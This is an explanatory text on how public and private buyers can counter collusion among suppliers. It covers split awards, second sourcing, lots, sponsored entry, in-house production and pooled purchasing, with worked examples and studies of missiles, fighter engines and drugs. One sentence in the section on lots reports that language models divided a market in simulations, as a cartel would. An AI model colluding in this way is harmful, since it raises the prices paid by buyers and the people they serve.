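When a buyer gives a whole contract to one supplier, the losing bidders may close their production lines before it buys again. The OECD warns that they may leave the market or become weaker competitors from lost experience, especially where one public buyer makes most of the purchases. A buyer can prevent this with a split award, which divides the contract between two or more suppliers. Second sourcing means keeping a second supplier able to produce, usually by giving it some of the work.

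A second supplier can also take over if the first has a fire or a faulty design, and it lets the buyer check the first supplier's cost claims. If a supplier says a missile costs 90 to build, the buyer will find that hard to dispute unless another firm is building the same missile for 75. Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, modelled a government that first buys a weapon from its developer and then lets a second source bid for the remaining production. They looked for initial contracts that would lead the developer to reveal its costs.

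### What a second supplier costs

If a buyer spends 100 a year and preparing a second supplier costs it 50, prices must fall by 10 per cent for the buyer to break even over five years. They must fall further if producing less raises each supplier's unit costs.

Guaranteeing the loser a share also weakens competition for the larger share. Suppose two firms can make an item for 80, and the buyer wants 100 units and will pay at most 100 for each. It buys 60 from the lower bidder and 40 from the other, each at its own bid. A firm that bids 100 and loses still earns 40 × 20 = 800. Winning the larger share at 93.3 would earn it the same, so neither firm will bid less than that, even without collusion. If the loser gets only 20 units, the firms may bid as low as 85, but 20 units may not be enough to keep a production line open.

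Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, concluded that a second source in defence procurement often has limited value and that buying from one firm is better in many cases. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* is somewhat more favourable to splitting the work, which sometimes lowers the buyer's expected cost in its two-period model, where firms learn by producing and entry is costly.

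### How two suppliers can raise the price of a split

Many buyers ask suppliers to price both the whole contract and a share of it, and then choose the cheapest combination. Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, showed that the outcome can closely resemble collusion, even though the buyer splits the work only if that costs no more than a single award.

Suppose it would cost either firm A or firm B 100 to do a whole job and 45 to do half of it, and each knows the other's costs. Splitting the job between them would lower the total cost to 90, perhaps because one firm doing everything would have to pay overtime. If the buyer refused to split the job, the firms would undercut each other until the price fell to 100.

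If the buyer allows a split, either firm can veto it by asking so much for its half that the two halves together cost more than a bid for the whole. A split therefore needs both firms' cooperation. Suppose each asks 55 for half and 110 for the whole, and the buyer, which pays 110 either way, splits the job. Each firm earns 10, and neither can do better by changing its bid:

- Asking less for its half gains a firm nothing, because it already has that half.
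- Asking more for its half makes the split dearer than 110. The buyer then gives everything to one firm, and each has only an even chance of earning 10.
- Offering the whole job for just under 110 wins it, but earns just under 10.

The firms can charge at most 55 for half the job, which is the extra cost of doing the whole job instead of half (100 − 45). If each asked 60 for half, it would earn 15, but it could win the whole job by bidding just under 120 and earn almost 20.

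The firms could also settle on a lower total, such as 100, but both earn most at 110. The buyer then pays 10 more than if it had ruled out a split, even though splitting cut the cost of the work by 10. If half the work cost only 40, the firms could charge 60 each, so a more efficient split can be worse for the buyer.

None of this requires patience or repeated business. Two firms that will never meet again can reach the same result in a single tender.

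In *Coordination in split award auctions* (1992), Anton and Yao extended the argument to firms that don't know each other's costs. Both firms ask the same price for half the contract, whatever their costs. A low-cost firm has no reason to ask less, since it would win the same half for less money.

### When a split still saves money

The buyer can limit what it will pay for half the contract. If it announces a maximum of 48 per half, each firm earns 3 from a split and nothing from competing for the whole job at 100. Both firms have a reason to accept, and the buyer pays 96 in total. With an ordinary reserve price, the buyer may end up with no supplier. Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009) point out in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* that a limit on the split price doesn't carry this risk, because the buyer can still award the whole contract to one firm.

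Their own example shows that splitting a contract can save money even when the buyer knows little about costs. With the figures multiplied by 100, each firm's cost for the whole job is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and only that firm knows it. Half the job costs a firm 20 less than half that amount. In the outcome that is best for the buyer, a firm with a cost below 120 bids to win everything, and two firms with costs above 120 split the job and are paid 80 each. The buyer pays 158 on average, compared with 167 if it never splits. Splitting saves money because two high-cost firms would otherwise have bid up to 200 for the whole job.

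The same rules also allow worse outcomes. If only firms with costs above 150 accept a split, they charge 95 for each half, and the buyer's average payment rises to 176. The buyer can prevent this by capping the price of a half at 80, but it must know the range of possible costs to set that cap.

A third supplier can solve the problem more directly. If firm C can also do half the job for 45, any split leaves one firm with nothing, and that firm will undercut a price of 55. Competition then brings the price of each half down to 45, and the buyer pays 90. Alcalde and Dahm propose a similar procedure that gives shares to the two most competitive bidders and bases the maximum price on the rejected bids. When the rejected suppliers are competitive enough, the buyer pays less than in a standard auction with one winner.

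### Missiles

Anton and colleagues also obtained the bids from three yearly tenders for an American missile. The officials who provided the bids suspected that the two suppliers were gaming the tenders. Each supplier quoted a price for the whole order and for various shares of it. Firm A had developed the missile and transferred the technology to firm B.

| Year | Cheapest offer for the whole order (million 2005 dollars) | Price paid for the split | Firm A's share | Extra cost of splitting |
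|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 404 | 500 | 86% | 24% |
| 2 | 480 | 548 | 66% | 14% |
| 3 | 382 | 428 | 43% | 12% |

The buyer turned down a cheaper offer every year, which showed the suppliers that it would pay extra for a split. By the third year, the four ways it could divide the order differed in total price by less than 2 million dollars. Anton and colleagues interpret this as bidding to lose, in which each firm asks a high price for the whole order to steer the buyer towards a split, but they are cautious about drawing conclusions from a single programme.

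The price per missile nevertheless fell by roughly 36 per cent between the first year and the third, allowing for a first order about a quarter smaller than the others. Some of this fall probably came from learning, which a single supplier would also have achieved. The offers for the whole order don't show what a sole supplier would have charged, because B might not have been there to bid in the third year if A had won everything in the first.

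Lyon (2000), in *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement*, studied 14 missile systems with an average of 12.5 years of production. He found no apparent savings from a second supplier for missiles with simple guidance systems. For the average complex missile, unit costs were lower by the seventh year of dual sourcing. The difference fits the theory that suppliers can coordinate more easily when they know each other's costs, which is more likely with simple technology. Lyon left open whether the savings justified the cost of transferring the technology and the possible loss of incentives for research.

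In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (2006), Lyon found that second sources significantly reduced the military's procurement costs. The military used them more often after a supplier had quality problems and where tacit collusion was likely to be difficult. Lyon corrected for this because it could distort a simple comparison of programmes with one and two suppliers. However, his result comes largely from programmes where buyers had less reason to fear collusion.

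Not every study finds savings. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) used price data from four missile programmes with competing suppliers and found losses in all four.

### Fighter engines

In the early 1980s, Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for America's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The Air Force, unhappy with the engines' reliability, invited General Electric to compete. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, the Air Force stated in its 1983 request for proposals that it would consider the effects of "dual awards", the first sign that it might split the order. For 1985 it bought General Electric engines for the F-16 and Pratt & Whitney engines for the F-15. The companies then competed every year for the larger share. General Electric won 75 per cent of the first order, but its share had fallen to 39 per cent by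 1989.

*Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition* (1984), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that splitting the Air Force's engine order between two companies cost more than giving it all to either one, but still considered the split reasonable. The Air Force expected savings in later competitions, more responsive contractors, a larger industrial base for wartime and protection against disruption. General Electric also offered better warranty terms under a split award than for the whole order.

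The Air Force got more reliable engines, its main aim, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (2009). Competition may not fully explain this. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) attributes the programmes' success partly to low technical risk, because both companies were modifying existing engines.

When Congress wanted a second engine for the newer F-35 fighter, it ordered three reviews of the cost. The magazine reported that the reviews estimated the savings needed to break even at 12, 25 and 40 per cent. Two of them concluded that the programme was unlikely to save money unless the companies also competed for long-term maintenance. Because the estimates varied so widely, the decision depended heavily on how much Congress valued insurance against a fault that could ground the whole fleet.

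The earlier competition did leave the Air Force with two capable suppliers. The Air Force later planned to buy General Electric engines for the F-15EX without a competition, but Breaking Defense reported that it dropped the plan after Pratt & Whitney protested in 2020. General Electric still won the contract.

### Dividing a contract into lots

A buyer can also set the shares before the tender by dividing the contract into lots and asking for bids on each. If there are as many equal lots as bidders, a ring can give each member one lot in every tender, without rotating wins or making side payments. Language models have arrived at similar divisions of a market in simulations.

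Suppose three firms bid in every tender, and their ring earns a total profit of 60 each time, however the buyer divides the work. The firms make no side payments and take turns winning when there are fewer lots than firms. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which they can sustain collusion.

| Equal lots in each tender | No limit on lots won | Limit of one lot per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
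| 2 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 |

Fewer lots make collusion harder because at least one firm wins nothing in each tender. Limiting how many lots each firm can win makes collusion easier. With three lots and a limit of one per firm, a firm that has its own lot cannot win another, so the firms can charge the maximum price even if they place no value on future profits.

The OECD's 2025 guidelines, which draw on a 2018 checklist for lots, advise buyers in concentrated markets not to make the number of lots equal to the number of likely bidders, or a multiple of it. The OECD also generally advises against limiting how many lots one firm can win, which may discourage firms that want more work. But it accepts that a limit can protect future competition where one firm might otherwise win everything and new suppliers would find it hard to enter.

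Unequal lots help the buyer only a little. If the three lots bring profits of 30, 20 and 10, the firm with the smallest lot has the most to gain by undercutting. But the ring can promise it the largest lot next time, so the threshold rises only from 0.67 to 0.69. If the sizes change unpredictably, each firm can expect only an average profit of 20 from each later tender, and the threshold rises to 0.71. Unequal lots probably cause a ring more trouble than these figures show, because its members also have to agree on what each lot is worth.

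Giosa, in *Division of Public Contracts Into Lots and Bid Rigging*, draws two rules from economic theory. There should be fewer lots than expected bidders, and at least one more lot than established suppliers, with the extra lot reserved for newcomers. With three established suppliers, a buyer therefore needs at least four lots and at least five expected bidders. A buyer can follow both rules only if it expects at least two newcomers.

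### One large contract or several small ones?

A single large contract gives ring members more reason to undercut each other, but it may be too big for a small firm to take on. If the same three firms would bid either way, the buyer loses no competitors by combining three equal lots into one contract, and the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.67 to 0.75. This breaks the ring only if the firms' discount factor lies between those figures. Firms with a discount factor of 0.9 would collude under either arrangement, so the buyer would do better to look for new bidders.

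Smaller lots can attract new bidders, but a single newcomer may not lower prices much. Suppose the ring's members can do each of three jobs for 80 and charge 100, and a small outside firm could do any one of them for 85. To keep the newcomer out, the ring would have to charge about 85 for each of the three jobs, and its profit would fall from 60 to 15. If it lets the newcomer have one job at close to 100, it still earns 40 on the other two. Dividing the contract lowers prices much more if several newcomers compete for the same lot.

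The OECD also suggests allowing bids on single lots and on combinations of lots. Small firms can then bid for one lot, while a ring member can still undercut the others on the whole contract. With only two suppliers, however, these rules let firms A and B charge 110 for a job that would otherwise cost the buyer 100. In that case the buyer needs a third bidder or a limit on what it will pay for a split contract.

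New bidders can also perform worse. Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026), in *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, studied a rule that made American defence agencies advertise certain contracts. Wider competition lowered contract prices but led to larger cost overruns and longer delays. A buyer that divides work to attract small firms should therefore compare the final cost of each job, not just the winning bids.

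## Can a buyer bring in a new supplier or make the product itself?

Smaller lots attract new bidders only where suitable firms already exist. Where none exist, a buyer can help a new supplier start (sponsored entry) or make the product itself (backward integration).

Bringing in a new supplier and making the product in-house are both expensive, but the threat alone may be enough to lower the price. Katz (1987), in *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination*, modelled a monopolist whose customers differ in how easily they could make its product themselves. In this model, as Smith and Thanassoulis (2009) summarise it in *Upstream Competition and Downstream Buyer Power*, a large buyer can spread the cost of a new source over more units, so the monopolist has to charge it less.

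### What the threat is worth

Suppose colluding can makers charge canneries 50 for a case of cans that costs 20 to make. A cannery could build its own can plant, which would have a fixed cost of F a year plus c for each case. If the cannery needs q cases a year, its own cans would cost c + F/q per case, and it won't pay the can makers more than that. In the table, F is 10 million and c is 20.

| Cases needed per year | Cost per case of making them | Highest price the can makers can charge | Can makers' yearly profit from this cannery |
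|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 | 50 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 30 | 30 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 21 | 21 | 10 million |

The medium cannery will accept a mark-up of up to 10 and the large one only 1, although neither has built anything. The small cannery doesn't benefit, because it would need about 333,000 cases a year to make its own cans for less than 50.

The can makers earn the same total mark-up from a medium cannery as from a large one, because neither will pay more in mark-ups than the fixed cost of a plant. Ten medium canneries would therefore pay 100 million in mark-ups between them. If they could build one plant together, which would be a form of group buying, they would pay only 10 million.

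In the American can industry, which the economist James McKie studied in *Tin Cans and Tin Plate* (1959), large buyers could credibly threaten to make their own cans. Campbell Soup made its own cans for decades.

Like any outside option, the threat lowers the collusive price, but it makes collusion harder to sustain only if the can makers expect to lose orders.

### Should every buyer pay the same price?

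If the law made the can makers charge everyone the same price, the large cannery's threat could protect other canneries too. With one large and one medium cannery, the can makers would charge 21 and earn 11 million, because at 30 the large cannery would leave and they would earn only 10 million. With a second medium cannery, they would earn 20 million at 30 and only 12 million at 21, so they would charge 30 and lose the large cannery.

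Katz found that under reasonable assumptions, letting a monopolist charge buyers different prices makes every buyer pay more, even the one that could make the product itself. This can happen because the buyers compete with one another. If a large cannery's rivals pay more for cans, the cannery can win some of their customers, so it may accept a higher price itself before building its own can plant.

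The result can be the opposite when nobody believes the threat. O'Brien (2014), in *The welfare effects of third-degree price discrimination in intermediate good markets*, found that letting a seller charge buyers different prices then lowers the price they pay if they are identical, and often lowers the average price if they differ. A seller that has to offer everyone the same discount has more reason to refuse it. The concrete producer, for example, had ten other customers who would have demanded the lower price too.

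### What makes the threat credible?

Sellers can ignore a threat that takes too long to carry out. Suppose the medium cannery would respond to a price of 50 by building its own can plant, and would stop buying cans for good once the plant opened. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the can makers' profit from charging the cannery 30 for ever is worth 100 million today. If the plant takes three years to build, the profit from charging 50 until it opens is worth 81 million. If it takes four years, that profit is worth 103 million, so the threat no longer deters them from charging 50.

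A patent can rule out entry no matter how large the buyer is. In other industries, the obstacle is the fixed cost. Smith and Thanassoulis mention the criticism that this cost may be too high even for the largest buyers.

Sellers can also wait until a newcomer has built its plant and then cut their prices. Suppose an independent firm builds a can plant to supply the medium cannery, expecting to sell the cannery 1 million cases at 31. The old suppliers cut their price to 22, and the cannery goes back to them. The newcomer has no customer but still has to pay 10 million a year for the plant. Once the newcomer closes, the old suppliers can raise their price to 50 again.

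A newcomer that expects this will want a long contract before it builds. If the cannery promises to pay 31 for several years, its competitors may later be able to buy cans for 22. But the price is 22 only because the newcomer entered, and 31 is still well below 50.

The cannery could instead promise the newcomer only half its orders. The newcomer would then have to charge 40 a case for those orders to cover its costs, but it could compete for the other half at any price above 20. If competition brought the price of that half down to 22, the cannery would pay an average of 31. Either way, the cannery should agree the price before the plant opens, since a newcomer with no fixed price could join the collusion. A fourth can maker raises the lowest discount factor at which collusion holds from 0.67 to 0.75, so firms with a discount factor of 0.9 could still collude.

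A buyer can make its threat to make the product itself more convincing by producing a small part of what it needs. It then knows the real costs and can expand faster than if it started from nothing. For example, a company might run some AI models on its own computers and rent others.

### Owning the brand instead of the factory

British supermarkets have found a cheaper way to make suppliers replaceable. Smith and Thanassoulis interviewed executives who bought and sold fresh milk, which three large dairy companies supplied. The milk came in the supermarkets' own packaging, so shoppers would not notice a change of dairy. A supermarket had to give a dairy only three months' notice. One dairy's sales to the four largest supermarkets fell from 575 million litres a year in November 2004 to 350 million in January 2005, while the total amount those supermarkets bought hardly changed.

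Supermarkets could replace a supplier of own-label soft drinks in 2 to 12 weeks. When one drinks company lost 10 per cent of its volume in 2005, its operating margin fell by almost half.

In 2008 Britain's Competition Commission found that very large retailers paid about 19 per cent less than very small ones for own-label goods and less popular brands. A retailer that owns the label has already done part of the supplier's work, so a new dairy, for example, only has to fill the bottles. But neither the interviews nor the price comparison tested whether own labels break up collusion.

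### Who pays for the new supplier?

Even when a new supplier would save buyers far more than it costs, each buyer may wait for another to pay. Suppose ten medium canneries pay 50 a case, and a newcomer would bring the price down to 40 for all of them if it were given 30 million a year. Together the canneries would save 100 million a year, but each would save only 10 million, so none will pay the 30 million alone.

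If the canneries compete with one another, the sponsor does even worse. Its rivals get the same cheaper cans without paying for the newcomer, and can use the saving to undercut the sponsor. The sponsor could prevent this by reserving all the newcomer's cans for itself, but the other canneries would still buy from the old suppliers.

Buyers can also share the cost of setting up a new supplier. In 2018 a group of American hospital systems and charities founded Civica Rx, a non-profit supplier of generic drugs. It began by buying from existing manufacturers, delivered its first drugs in 2019 and later built its own plant in Virginia. Hospitals commit to buying agreed quantities, which gives Civica and its manufacturers some protection if rivals temporarily cut their prices. The founders wanted to end shortages as well as high prices, so Civica's survival does not by itself show that sponsoring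 a new supplier defeats collusion.

Sponsors can also withdraw their support before a new supplier is ready. Congress funded the development of a second engine for the F-35 fighter for years, although the Pentagon repeatedly tried to stop it. The Pentagon ended its contract with the developers, General Electric and Rolls-Royce, in April 2011. The two companies briefly continued with their own money but gave up that December, leaving Pratt & Whitney as the only supplier. A government that sets its budget every year finds it hard to commit to the long-term funding that a new supplier needs.

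### How competition authorities judge powerful buyers

Competition authorities mostly hear about powerful buyers from sellers that want to merge. These sellers argue that their customers are strong enough to resist a price increase or break up any collusion among the remaining sellers.

The 2010 American merger guidelines had a section called "Powerful Buyers", which Kirkwood reads as recognising countervailing power. The authorities would consider whether such buyers could make the product themselves, sponsor a new supplier or undermine coordination among sellers. But they did not presume that powerful buyers made a merger harmless, and also considered whether the merged firm could still overcharge other customers. Elsewhere, the guidelines noted that a large buyer might weaken coordination by offering a few large contracts and not revealing how it chose between suppliers.

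The 2023 guidelines that replaced them have no section on powerful buyers. The main defences they cover are that one of the firms would otherwise fail, that new competitors would enter, and that the merger would make the firms more efficient. Merging sellers that rely on a customer's ability to sponsor a newcomer would therefore probably have to show that the newcomer would enter soon enough and be large enough to prevent the harm.

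The European Union has kept a separate test. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026), the draft of its new merger guidelines, covers buyers that can credibly threaten to do any of the following within a reasonable time:

- switch to another supplier
- make the product themselves
- sponsor a new or growing supplier, for example by promising it large orders
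- stop buying the seller's other products, or delay buying durable ones

Customers may have enough power if they can threaten to move a substantial part of their orders, even if they can't move them all. But that power has to survive the merger. If a railway gets a good price from one train maker by threatening to buy from another, it loses that threat when the two merge. On this point, the draft cites the proposed merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom, which the EU blocked in 2019.

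Under the draft, high profit margins before the merger count as a sign that customers have little power. The Commission would also ask whether buyers have a reason to use their power, since a buyer may not want to sponsor a new supplier if doing so would also lower its competitors' costs.

For newcomers in general, the draft typically requires evidence of concrete plans to enter. The Commission normally expects entry within two years, although it may accept a longer period. It considers the fear of entry alone unlikely to make up for the loss of an existing competitor, unless the newcomer would operate on a large enough scale. In Katz's model, by contrast, the fear that the buyer will build its own plant is enough to hold the price down. The Commission's caution seems reasonable, because merging sellers have an incentive to exaggerate what their customers could do.

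Gleiss Lutz's *Draft of the New EU Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission published the draft on 30 April 2026 to replace its 2004 and 2008 guidelines, and said it might already apply the new approach in suitable cases. On 1 December, the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, told the European Parliament that officials were still clarifying parts of the text, including how to assess innovation, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas "afina" la versión final de las normas* (2026). Three days later, Sofokleousin.gr's *Πράσινο φως σε μεγάλες συγχωνεύσεις στην ΕΕ* (2026) reported that the EU was expected to approve the final version early the following week.

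### Buyers left out, and buyers that change sides

One buyer's threat may not protect other buyers. When the can makers can charge different prices, the large cannery pays 21, the medium one 30 and the small one 50. In *The Economics of Buyer Power*, Inderst objects to relying on powerful buyers when suppliers merge for this reason. He also doubts that, even for strong buyers, buyer power can generally replace competition, since a merger may leave suppliers with less reason to invest and innovate. The draft European guidelines similarly reject buyer power as a defence if it would protect only some customers.

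A sponsored supplier helps small buyers more if it sells to everyone. Even a buyer's own plant can help them if the sellers believe it might start supplying outsiders. But a buyer that sells the product to others also has a reason to want high prices.

Suppose the medium cannery builds a plant that can make 3 million cases a year. It uses 1 million and sells the other 2 million to other canneries at the collusive price of 50, earning 60 million before the plant's fixed cost. A price war that cut the price to 20 would now cost the cannery 60 million a year, whereas it would have saved the cannery 30 million a year when it bought all its cans.

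Even if the cannery sold no cans, it might prefer its competitors to keep paying 50 while its own cans cost 30. A buyer that owns its supplier can also stop it from giving discounts to other buyers. *Retail Competition Percolating through to Suppliers* argues that an independent supplier is tempted to give one retailer a lower price in return for a fixed payment, at the expense of that retailer's rivals, and that integration between supplier and retailer can end such deals.

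A buyer that sponsors an independent supplier under a long contract has less reason to side with the can sellers, because it still gains when cans become cheaper. Small canneries also have more to gain from this arrangement, provided the contract lets the new supplier sell to them.

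## Does buying together strengthen buyers against colluding sellers?

Canneries that are each too small to build a can plant might still get cheaper cans by negotiating as a group. Buying together, which governments usually call pooled procurement, can make orders larger and spread the cost of expert purchasing staff. It also lets the group promise all its business to one seller.

### Larger orders

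Combining orders does more to hinder collusion when the orders would otherwise arrive at different times. If twelve hospitals already order on the same day every month, a seller can undercut its rivals on all twelve orders at once, so merging them into one changes little.

Suppose twelve hospitals each order once a year, each in a different month, from the same three sellers, whose discount factor is 0.96 per month. Three sellers can sustain collusion if the discount factor between orders is at least 0.67, so these sellers can collude easily. If all twelve hospitals order together every January, the discount factor between orders falls to 0.96¹², or 0.61, and collusion fails. As with the school's computers, this advantage shrinks if the sellers also meet every month in other tenders, so the group needs to include a large part of the market.

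Some of the evidence that large buyers can weaken collusion comes from the laboratory. A 2013 experiment by Ruffle supported Snyder's theory of large buyers and tacit collusion, according to Jeon and Menicucci's *On the Unprofitability of Buyer Groups When Sellers Compete* (2018).

### Promising everything to one seller

Even a small group can gain. *Buyer groups as strategic commitments* (Dana, 2012) shows that buyers who prefer different sellers can make those sellers compete harder by promising to buy from only one of them.

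Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each need a scanner. Two makers, A and B, can each produce one at a cost of 40. North values A's scanner at 120 and B's at 100, while South values B's at 120 and A's at 100. If the hospitals buy separately, B can offer North a price as low as 40, which would leave North a gain of 60. A has to match that gain, so it charges North 60. B charges South 60 for the same reason.

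If the hospitals promise to buy both scanners from one maker, each maker's offer is worth 220 to them in total. Neither maker has a loyal customer any more, and competition pushes the price down to 40.

| | Buying separately | Buying both from A |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each scanner | 60 | 40 |
| North's gain | 60 | 80 |
| South's gain | 60 | 60 |
| Makers' total profit | 40 | 0 |

South gives up its favourite scanner, and the lower price only just makes up for that. North keeps its favourite but can no longer choose again if A disappoints it. North could pay South 10 to share the benefit, leaving each with a gain of 70. The makers lose more than the hospitals gain, because South now uses a scanner that suits it less well.

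The promise is less effective against makers that collude. When the hospitals buy separately, each maker can charge its own customer 120 and earn 80. A maker that undercuts can also sell to the other hospital for almost 100, which raises its profit to 140. In the price war that follows, it still earns 20 from its own customer. The threshold is therefore (140 − 80)/(140 − 20) = 0.50.

The makers could charge the group 220 for both scanners and earn 140. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects to earn 70. A maker that undercuts earns 140 and then nothing, so the threshold is (140 − 70)/140, again 0.50. The joint order makes undercutting more profitable, but it also makes the makers lose more in the price war. If the makers have to take turns and cannot pay each other, the threshold rises to about 0.62, so the promise then helps the buyers somewhat.

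*Retail Mergers, Buyer Power and Product Variety* (Inderst and Shaffer, 2007) studies shops that merge and then commit to a single supplier. Suppliers that expect such mergers make their products more alike, since a product that only some shops want is unlikely to win the whole order. Consumers may therefore lose variety even before the merged retailer drops a supplier. *Group Buying Commitment and Sellers’ Competitive Advantages* (Chen and Li, 2013) concludes that committing to a single supplier benefits buyers when rival products are of similar quality but can make them worse off in other cases.

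Without the promise, forming a group may achieve nothing. If North and South negotiate together but remain free to choose, each will still pick its favourite at 60. Jeon and Menicucci show that such a group can even leave buyers worse off when each extra unit costs more to make than the last. To take business from a rival, a seller can offer to supply one separate buyer in full. If the buyers form a group, the seller has to offer to supply all of them, which may cost too much. Sellers then have fewer profitable ways to take business from each other, so they are under less pressure to cut prices. This result assumes that the sellers settle on the outcome that suits them best, which is reasonable where they may be colluding.

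Jeon and Menicucci also find that a buyer group makes a new seller more likely to enter. Buyers may therefore have to choose between attracting a new seller and getting better terms once it enters.

### Shared expertise

Small buyers often lack the staff to estimate costs or compare suppliers. If ten clinics share a purchasing expert, each pays a tenth of the salary. The expert also sees the bids submitted to all ten, which makes statistical tests for bid rigging more practical.

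*Pooled Procurement of Drugs in Low and Middle Income Countries* (Dubois, Lefouili and Straub, 2020) cites Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, who found less waste in Italian public purchasing when it was pooled. It also cites a Brazilian study by Barbosa and Fiuza, who concluded that adding buyers with poor credit may raise the price for the whole group. A well-run hospital may therefore lose by joining a group whose other members pay late.

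### Pooled drug purchases

Dubois and colleagues examined 40 medicines in Kerala, the Philippines, Senegal, Serbia, Tunisia, Zambia and three South African provinces, mostly between 2015 and 2017. Generic versions were available for over 95 per cent of their observations. They compared the prices that central public bodies, public bodies buying separately, and private buyers paid for the same drug in the same country and year.

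Central buyers paid about a third less than private ones. The difference falls to 28 per cent when the comparison is limited to the same product, and to 14 per cent after a further correction for the possibility that governments centralise the purchases on which they expect to save most. The study gives the last two figures as 33 and 15 per cent because, like Ellison and Snyder's, it reports logarithms. Public bodies that bought separately did not pay significantly less than private buyers, which suggests that the discount comes from centralisation.

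The discount was smaller where fewer firms dominated supply. Dubois and colleagues measured concentration by adding the squares of the sellers' market shares, which gives 100 per cent for one seller, 50 for two equal sellers and 33 for three. In their corrected estimates, the discount disappears at 46 per cent, which about a fifth of their sample exceeded. Without the correction, it disappears only at 87 per cent, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

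This is discouraging for buyers who face collusion, because three sellers that coordinate perfectly behave like one. But Dubois and colleagues did not look for collusion, and they could not separate the effect of stronger bargaining from that of larger orders.

Wang and Bin Zahur (2024) studied drug purchases by 106 countries between 2007 and 2017 in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, and reached a partly different conclusion. Pooling within a country worked best for large buyers in unconcentrated markets, while pooling between countries worked best for small buyers in concentrated ones. One possible reason is that an international tender attracts manufacturers that would not bother to enter a small country's market.

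Evidence on HIV drugs is also mixed. Dubois and colleagues cite Kim and Skordis-Worrall, who found that pooled purchasing by the Global Fund, an international health financing body, lowered the price of efavirenz by 16 to 19 per cent. Wirtz and others used the same price database to study twelve HIV drugs and found no effect of the quantity bought on price.

The fall in vaccine prices is more striking. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, buys vaccines for many poorer countries. In 2016 it announced that six manufacturers would supply a vaccine against five childhood diseases at an average of 84 cents a dose, about half the previous price. Several of them had entered the market since the early 2000s, so pooling alone does not explain the fall. UNICEF also divided the order among the six, accepting less competitive pressure than a single award would create in order to keep more suppliers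 in business.

### Losing suppliers and members

A group that chooses a single winner can drive out the suppliers it rejects, as any large buyer can. If B stops making scanners after losing the joint order, A can charge the hospitals 220 for the next pair, or 110 each. The hospitals would have done better to keep buying separately at 60.

A single supplier also exposes every member to the same shortage. In the study by Dubois and colleagues, the Philippine government's central purchases covered 8 drugs and came from an average of four manufacturers a year, while public bodies there that bought separately used 163 manufacturers for 21 drugs. The difference partly reflects the longer list of drugs, but central buying may also leave many alternative manufacturers without public orders.

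Members may also take a long time to agree on what to buy. If a joint contract would save 14 per cent on a year's purchases but starts three months late, members who buy at the old price in the meantime save only 10.5 per cent that year. If members have to wait for the contract before buying, patients may go without treatment.

The rejected supplier has a reason to break up the group. Even if North has promised to pay South 10, B can offer South the scanner it prefers for 45, which would raise South's gain from 70 to 75. Once A expects South to leave, it no longer has to compete for a joint order and can charge North 60. The group therefore needs a binding commitment from its members, such as a minimum quantity that each must buy.

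Buying groups that depend on outside funding can also disappear when it stops. The Center for Global Development's *Pooling Is Not a Panacea* (2019) describes how poorer countries benefited from pooled purchasing organised by donors and must find another way to combine their demand as that support ends.

### When the middleman gains from high prices

Many buyers leave the negotiations to a specialist firm. In the United States, pharmacy benefit managers (PBMs) negotiate rebates on medicines for health insurers. They can make rival drug makers compete, much as a hospital formulary does, by threatening to give a drug worse coverage. But PBMs may earn more when rebates are larger, even if the price after the rebate stays the same.

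*Do Middlemen Raise Drug Costs?* (Che, 2025) uses Eliquis, a drug that prevents blood clots, to illustrate the problem. The patient in the example pays 10 per cent of the list price, which is the price before any rebate.

| List price | Rebate | Patient pays | Insurer pays after rebate | Drug makers receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $60 | $10 | $30 | $40 |
| $200 | $160 | $20 | $20 | $40 |

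Doubling the list price doubles what the patient pays, although the drug makers receive no more. If the PBM kept a tenth of the rebate, its income would rise from $6 to $16. Patients might recover some of the money through lower insurance premiums, but those who need the drug would still pay more.

Che built a model of the market for anti-clotting drugs in Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, to estimate what would happen if PBMs disappeared and insurers negotiated for themselves. Average prices would hardly change. Large insurers would still get good rebates, but small ones would lose them and might have to merge. This supports the case for small buyers to negotiate together.

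In the model, changing who receives the rebate would help patients more than removing the middleman. If insurers had to base the patient's share on the price after the rebate, patients would pay about 25 per cent less at the pharmacy and use 8 per cent more of the drugs. Each consumer would gain $22 to $25 a year. Direct negotiation by Medicare, without rebates, would benefit society only slightly more, at $7 per person compared with $6.

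These results depend on Che's assumptions about bargaining, because the rebates each insurer receives are secret. They also concern patented drugs, not colluding sellers. But the conflict of interest would matter under collusion too, since a middleman that earns a share of rebates has little reason to object when sellers raise list prices together.

Suppliers also pay the purchasing groups that negotiate for American hospitals. Congress exempted these fees from the federal law against kickbacks in 1986, and they are often no more than 3 per cent of what the hospitals spend. If one supplier charges $100 and pays a 3 per cent fee, while another charges $95 and pays 1 per cent, the group earns more from the more expensive contract. Some groups return part of their fees to the hospitals, which reduces this conflict of interest.

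In a small pilot study in 2002, GAO compared prices for pacemakers and safety needles in one American city and found that purchasing groups often got worse prices than hospitals that negotiated for themselves. The study was too limited to show that the fees caused this, but it does show that a large group doesn't always get a lower price. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Provides Comprehensive Analysis of Competitor Collaborations to FTC and DOJ* asks the American authorities to treat these groups as a separate category and to take their effects on suppliers as seriously as their effects on customers.

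### Joint purchasing or a buyers' cartel?

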